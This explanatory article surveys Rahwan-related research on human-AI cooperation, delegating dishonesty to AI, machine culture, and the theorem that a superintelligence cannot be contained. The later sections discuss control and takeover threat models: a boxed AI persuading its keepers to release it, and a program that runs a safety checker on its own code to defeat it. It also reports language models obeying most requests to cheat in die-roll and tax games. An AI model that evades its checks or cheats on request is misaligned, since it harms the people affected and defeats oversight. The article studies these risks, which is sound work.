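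*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) suggests that telling people they are playing a machine need not reduce cooperation so much, at least when the two can talk freely. In the study, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. People cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it, 84% when they could chat once before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. People who played one another and chatted before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those playing the AI, but that gap was on the edge of statistical significance and faded in later games. No human pairs played in silence, so the study does not contradict the 2019 finding about silent bots.

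Talking with a machine does not always make people cooperate with it as much as they would with a person. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) paired 1,152 people with a new partner in each of ten rounds and let them exchange messages first. (Talal Rahwan, not Iyad, is a co-author; he also worked on the 2019 study.) The researchers gave their AI agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas and told participants when they were dealing with a machine. Only the fair agents, which balanced their own interest against the joint one, got as much cooperation as human partners did. The cooperative agents kept every promise and still got less, apparently because some people took advantage of them. In Anwar and Georgalos's games, GPT-5.2 also started out generous, but it retaliated when people defected.

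The label may matter even less in a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, gave each of four players 100 tokens a round to keep or put into a common pot. The pot grew by half and was then split equally, so a player got back 0.375 tokens for each one contributed. The fourth player was always a bot, which the researchers described to some groups as human and to others as AI. With 236 participants, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens in average contributions. However, players saw only the group's total, so they could not have singled out the AI for worse treatment.

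### Cheating through a machine

A machine can also affect whether people behave honestly. In their 2021 review "Bad machines corrupt good morals", Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan distinguished four roles in which it might do so: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. A salesperson could imitate a chatbot's exaggerations, take its advice to exaggerate, or work with it on a misleading pitch. The salesperson could also delegate the selling to the chatbot, telling it to increase sales without asking how, and so profit from a lie they never put into words.

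In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, including Iyad Rahwan as last author, reported 13 experiments. They used a standard test of honesty in which people see a die roll and report the number, earning one cent for a 1, two for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

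In the first study, of 597 Americans, some participants reported the rolls themselves and others had to instruct a simple program to do it. There were three ways of giving the instructions:

- Rules: the participant stated which number to report for each possible roll.
- Example data: the participant trained the program on one of three sets of earlier reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
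- Goals: the participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The figure fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with example data and 15% with goals. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues had predicted low honesty when participants instructed the machine through example data or goals. People avoid cheating partly because they do not want to think of themselves as cheats, and turning a dial towards profit feels less like lying than writing "if the roll is 2, report 6". The researchers had not expected honesty to drop when participants wrote rules, which make clear what the participant wants.

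The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have seemed honest just 14% of the time. Some may also have seen a middle position as a reasonable compromise between two good things. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead, but those numbers depended on the same dial.

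Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote such instructions for both a human and an AI agent, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more than they asked the human. But the human agents behaved very differently from the AI agents. Many who were asked to cheat on every die roll reported honestly, even though they could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what their instructor wanted.

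The team repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed 35% to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while AI agents obeyed about 95% in the die-roll game and 60% in the tax game. In the tax game, people did ask AI agents to cheat slightly more, instructing them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

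The researchers then tried three warnings on four language models: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or at the end of the user's request.

The prohibition at the end of the request worked best. In the die-roll game it was the only warning that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from cheating most of the time, whereas the older GPT-4 responded to all the warnings. It is also the least practical safeguard, because somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban on it, and a user who wants to cheat will not add the ban. Köbis and colleagues also recommended avoiding controls that let people claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their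 instructions, and always leaving people the option of doing a task themselves. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves in future.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to real work. The compliance rates are already dated, because the researchers tested the warnings in January 2025 on models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The results for rules, examples and goals do not depend on any language model. But the most anyone could gain by cheating on the die rolls was 25 cents, nobody risked a job or a fine, and no colleague was watching. Behaviour in the die-roll task does predict fare-dodging and deceptive selling, which is some reassurance, although those findings concern people who do the cheating themselves.

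The die-roll game also differs from most jobs in that lying is the only way to increase profit. A manager who tells a pricing program to maximise revenue may expect it to find better prices honestly, and most of the time it can. The request is therefore more innocent than the same setting on the experiment's dial, but it also gives a manager who suspects wrongdoing a better excuse. Köbis and colleagues cite a rental-pricing program, advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that fixed prices unlawfully. The experiments make it plausible that vague instructions encourage such conduct. They don't show how common it is in companies, where managers have more to gain and lose, and where software may leave a record of what they asked for.

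### Machine culture

People can keep using what they learn from a machine after the machine is gone. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), including Rahwan, proposed the term *machine culture* for culture that machines produce or pass on. They define culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. They argue that culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection, and that machines now influence all three.

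Machines can increase variation, the supply of different ideas. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human had a one in 10,000 chance of making. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but they suddenly got better after that match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also began inventing moves that differed from both AlphaGo's and their own earlier ones.

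Transmission is the passing of ideas from one person to another, usually with some loss. A chatbot can teach people what it has learned from human writing and may help revive a dying language. It can also pass on biases, such as assumptions about the gender of doctors and nurses, and it works poorly in languages with little written material.

Selection determines which ideas spread. When Twitter began recommending accounts to follow, the recommendations mostly benefited users who were already popular. People select too, for instance when users rate a chatbot's answers and its developers train it to produce more of the kind those users liked.

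Language models may also be changing the way people talk. *Machine Culture*, a project page on Rahwan's website, lists a 2024 paper by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, including Rahwan, that presents evidence of the models' influence on spoken communication. Speech is a better test of this influence than writing, because people can copy and paste a chatbot's words into what they write. However, a speaker may be reading from a script that a chatbot helped to write.

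An experiment can show more directly whether people learn from a machine and teach others what they learned. Rahwan's group first ran such an experiment in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. An algorithm's solutions improved people's performance for a while, but the gains did not last into later generations of participants. People also seemed to copy the algorithm's solutions less often than equally good human ones.

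Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of points, where each link was worth between −50 and +400. The best strategy was to take losing links early, because they led to the links worth +400. People rarely found it because they tend to avoid immediate losses, but a learning algorithm found it within five minutes by training on 1,000 networks.

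The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all players in later generations were human. Players in each later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

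Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the best strategy and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose to learn from a machine. The strategy lasted through every generation in nine of these 15 populations and died out in the other six. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each generation could describe it in writing, so they understood it and weren't just copying moves.

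The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the "age of machine culture" described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026). A population counted as keeping the strategy if its top performers did, even if most of the others had not learned it. The mixed populations' lead over the all-human ones also shrank, from about 405 points in the generation that learned from the machines to about 229 three generations later.

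Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task to meet three conditions they thought necessary: people seldom find the strategy by themselves, they can learn it, and they can see that it works. Many machine discoveries fail the second condition. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, but it has not yet given scientists new intuitions. The third condition is much easier to meet in a laboratory that displays everyone's average score. Most workplaces don't publish such scores, and a colleague whose method starts with losses may look bad at the job.

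## Can superintelligence be contained, and how does Rahwan see the risks of AI?

Science fiction science cannot help much with superintelligence, because no actor or mock-up can convincingly play a machine far more capable than any human. Rahwan's main work on the subject is mathematical. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can reliably tell whether a superintelligence would harm people. Rahwan was the last of its six authors. An early version had been online since 2016.

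The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided proposals for controlling a superintelligence into two groups. Some limit what the machine can do, for example by sealing it off from the outside world, running it on poor hardware or installing tripwires that shut it down. Others try to give it good motives, by programming ethical principles into it or teaching it to stay within limits. Alfonseca and colleagues reviewed the known weaknesses of both. A machine told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts. Complete isolation would make a machine useless, and one that only answers questions could still persuade its keepers to let it out.

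They then assumed the best case, in which experts can test the machine in a perfect box before deciding whether to release it. They asked whether the experts could have a procedure that always correctly determines if the machine is safe.

### From halting to harm

The proof builds on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input.

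In modern terms, the argument starts by supposing that someone has written such an algorithm, called Halt. A second programmer then writes a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no such algorithm can exist.

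Alfonseca and colleagues define two functions, where R is a program and D is its input, which for a superintelligence may be as complex as the state of the world:

- Harm(R, D) returns "yes" if running R on D would harm humans, and "no" otherwise.
- Control(R, D) blocks R if Harm returns "yes", and lets it run if Harm returns "no".

Control is what they mean by containment, and it depends entirely on Harm. To show that no algorithm can compute Harm, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any Turing machine T (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) and any input I, and does two things in order:

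1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

Step 1 hurts nobody, because a Turing machine by itself has no contact with the outside world. Step 2 happens only if step 1 comes to an end. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = "yes" if and only if T stops on I.

Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could solve the halting problem for any T and I by giving the checker HaltHarm, T and I. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

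To apply this general result about programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its programming language includes at least one instruction that harms humans. They conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can handle every case.

They added that people might not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. They argued that this follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result about halting to almost everything a program might do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. (Properties of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, can be easy to check.) But Rice's theorem only rules out a test that works on all programs. People could still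 recognise a particular superintelligence by what it did, just as they could see that AlphaGo played better than Lee Sedol without a method for rating every possible Go program.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made a similar objection to the main result within two months of its publication. In CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), they pointed out that engineers need to know about particular programs, and the theorem does not rule out proving that one of these is safe. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

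Some toy programs show the difference. Suppose, as in the 2021 proof, that a program can do harm only through one labelled instruction. A cautious checker could then block every program whose code contains that instruction:

| Program | What it does | Harmful? | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | prints "I am not dangerous" and stops | No | Allows it |
| Simulator | runs any Turing machine, then prints "finished" | No | Allows it |
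| Counter | counts to a trillion, then harms humans | Yes | Blocks it |
| Fermat | looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, and harms humans if it finds one | No | Blocks it |

Printer is CSER's own example. Nobody can say in general whether Simulator will finish, but it is harmless either way. A checker that simulated only the first few seconds would misjudge Counter. Fermat is harmless because no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. A checker given the proof could let the program run, whereas the cautious one raises a false alarm.

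The cautious checker never lets a harmful program run. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because the paper's definition of containment also requires Control to allow every harmless program, and this checker blocks Fermat. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that, at best, people would have to live with a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They did not mention that all those errors could be false alarms. Too many false alarms would make the machine pointless, but the theorem doesn't show how many a safe checker would have to raise.

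In its press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society said the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Rahwan explained there that if a containment algorithm went silent, "you would not know whether the containment algorithm is still analyzing the threat" or had already stopped the harmful AI, and he concluded that the algorithm would be unusable. It may be unusable, but it would not be dangerous, because Control starts a program only after Harm has returned "no".

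In the proof, harm is a labelled instruction, but a real checker would have to work out what an email, a share purchase or a chemical recipe leads to in the world. The proof leaves out this difficulty, which may well be the larger one.

CSER also questioned the step from all programs to a superintelligence, because being able to run any program is different from running it. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that people choose what to compute for reasons, and that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Simulator is a more formal example. It meets the paper's assumption, since it can run any Turing machine and its programming language may include the harmful instruction, yet it is provably harmless. The corollary also requires a machine whose harmful acts depend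 on how arbitrary computations turn out.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the suggestion that engineers should prove their systems safe. They argued that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and take in the state of the world. CSER's counterexample was an operating system that researchers had proved to be correctly implemented. But that proof relied on a precise specification of what the system should do, and nobody has one for "does not harm humans". CSER conceded that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

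CSER's researchers also observed that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but a superintelligence might make the effort. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program could contain a copy of the checker, run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted. A checker's error rate on ordinary programs would be a poor guide to its performance on a program like this. Cautious blocking would still work, since the checker can reject a program without predicting what it will do.

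### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to illustrate how extremely hard it can be to prove things about a single program, even a tiny one. Among the Turing machines with n internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on the tape. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every n, and when the paper appeared mathematicians knew them only up to n = 4. The best five-state machine, found in 1989, wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if machines this small are so difficult to analyse, a superintelligence must be harder still.

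In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the machine from 1989 was the champion. The collaborators wrote programs that recognise common ways a machine can run forever, and dealt with the hardest machines one by one.

The 2024 result doesn't contradict the 2021 paper, which had noted that undecidability does not stop anyone from solving the problem for a given n. Undecidability only means that the methods have to become more complex without limit as n grows. The six-state record holder at the time wrote a number of symbols that is more than 18,000 digits long, so nobody will settle that case by running the machine. But the 2024 result shows that a case can look hopeless for decades and still be provable.

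The comparison with AI is also weaker than it seems. Busy beaver researchers have to work out whether every machine of a given size halts, including those that are hardest to analyse, whereas engineers can discard a design they cannot analyse and choose another.

### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues suggest building AI only from operations with proven properties and making sure that it always stops. Stopping helps because if T is certain to stop, HaltHarm is certain to do harm, so there is no need to solve the halting problem to know that it will. A standard neural network already always stops, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each answer.

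If a system always stops and its inputs have a fixed size, engineers could in principle check every input, but in practice there are too many. An input of 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

Melo and colleagues therefore propose filtering each output through a separate "judge" program. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a stock answer known to be acceptable. The filter uses computing time and reduces accuracy somewhat. AI agents need a further safeguard, because they run a model in a loop that might never end. A counter can force them to stop after a set number of steps.

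A system that always stops can in principle be checked for safety, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it may still be unsafe. The main difficulty is writing the judge, which would have to capture human values. They also note that approving a model's outputs one at a time does not guarantee the safety of an agent that combines many of them.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that the proposal fails for a system that rewrites itself. Engineers may be able to verify one finite system at one moment, but the guarantee has to cover whatever finite system it becomes next. The objection relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no procedure can confirm all the statements that are true of every finite structure without also confirming some that are not.

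Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. No algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system that is safe now, whether its next version will be safe. A second AI could supervise the first, but it would have to be a general intelligence itself to audit one, and would then need its own supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep a safety certificate permanently.

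Like the 2021 paper, this argument leaves a gap between all possible systems and one that engineers have designed. Engineers could build a system that adopts a new version of itself only when that version is proven safe. It would reject some good improvements, just as the cautious checker blocks Fermat. They could also put the filter and the counter where the system cannot rewrite them, so that both apply unchanged to the outputs of every version. (Stopping a superintelligence from tampering with them would be Bostrom's boxing problem again.) Gumbau Mezquita discusses several such methods and argues that each sacrifices some generality, speed or exactness. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the sacrifice is too great.

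The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title suggests. People use smartphones without proof that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, and in practice they are confident that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it "not obvious" that such practical safety would extend to superintelligence, particularly since machines that learn are harder to predict. They accepted that computability theory cannot answer that question, but thought it does show limits to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk.

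### Rahwan's public views on AI risk

Later, at a 2025 conference in Abu Dhabi, Rahwan said it was very important to have AI systems "policing" other AI systems, according to The National's *AI can change the world, but humans must remain 'in charge'*. He compared regulation to the seat belts, speed limits and building standards that made fast cars tolerable. These measures don't contradict the proof, because they can reduce harm without guaranteeing that there will be none. He also said "I don't think machines will take over" and predicted that humans would always be in charge. That is more confident than the paper, which left the matter open.

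He had been more guarded two years earlier. In *The challenges posed by the information revolution* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2023), he described a possible "existential conflict" with machines more competent than humans in every domain. He said such concerns "must be taken seriously", along with more immediate ones about jobs, fake news and bias. He does not appear to have returned to the containment proof, or to superintelligence by name, in 2025 or 2026.

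His recent warnings are mostly about AI agents that companies are already introducing. In *What does it take to design Generative AI responsibly?* (2026), an interview published by the Berlin AI research institute BIFOLD, he named two risks that concern him most. The first is the moral distancing he had studied in the delegation experiments, where people could tell a machine to seek profit without explicitly telling it to cheat. The second is that developers test agents one at a time but deploy many together. The agents may then imitate one another, converge on the same strategies and amplify one another's mistakes. Even proving that each agent is safe by itself would not rule this out. Rahwan called for tests on whole populations of agents and on markets, logs that auditors can inspect, and clear rules on liability.

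He also set three conditions for using autonomous systems responsibly. Before anyone deploys a system at scale, experiments and field trials should provide evidence of its effects on people. The design should make it hard to obtain a result without taking responsibility for the means. And because forecasts will often be wrong, people should prefer deployments they can undo. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because of the dilemma Collingridge described.

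He was clearer about the role of the public than the 2018 Moral Machine paper had been. He said public opinion is essential but "not automatic policy", since it shows what people will accept and not what is right. In 2025, Fondazione CRT, the Italian foundation that funds the Lagrange Prize, gave a bolder account of his views, saying his data demonstrate that no universal ethics for AI can exist, so communities should deliberate about which values their machines reflect. Surveys showing that people disagree about ethics can't establish that none of the answers is right, but the case for deliberation does not depend on that claim.

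In November 2026 a panel that included Rahwan published the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford-based project that assesses the field every five years. The report's subjects include the concentration of frontier AI development, military uses, public participation and international governance (Winter, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved*). The panel regards the deployment of AI as a collective choice, according to a summary published by Stanford HAI, the institute that administers the study. This view is close to the idea behind society-in-the-loop.

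Rahwan discussed the report in an interview published by the Max Planck Society as *AI has become a major force shaping our world* and, in German, by hpd as *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden*. He said that the previous AI100 report, from 2021, had failed to foresee the success of ChatGPT. Forecasters underestimated progress partly because developers got new abilities by using more data and computing power, without the usual conceptual breakthroughs. The 2026 report is more cautious about how long this can continue. Winter lists among its main conclusions that scaling is running into shortages of data and computing power, and that developers are shifting towards models that reason for longer when they answer.

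In the same interview, Rahwan said that people may be underestimating how much AI will change culture. Writing, television and the internet each changed how people store and pass on knowledge. He said that people can now, for the first time, interact with systems that have access to much of humanity's knowledge and can produce new ideas. He thought it was too early to say how this will affect people's ability to forget or how they communicate with future generations.

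The introduction to the interview also mentions the growing concentration of AI power and Europe's need to use its "Sputnik moment", an allusion to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into investing in science. It describes Rahwan as still optimistic that AI will speed up scientific discovery. In Abu Dhabi he had said he expected AI to bring cures for many diseases.
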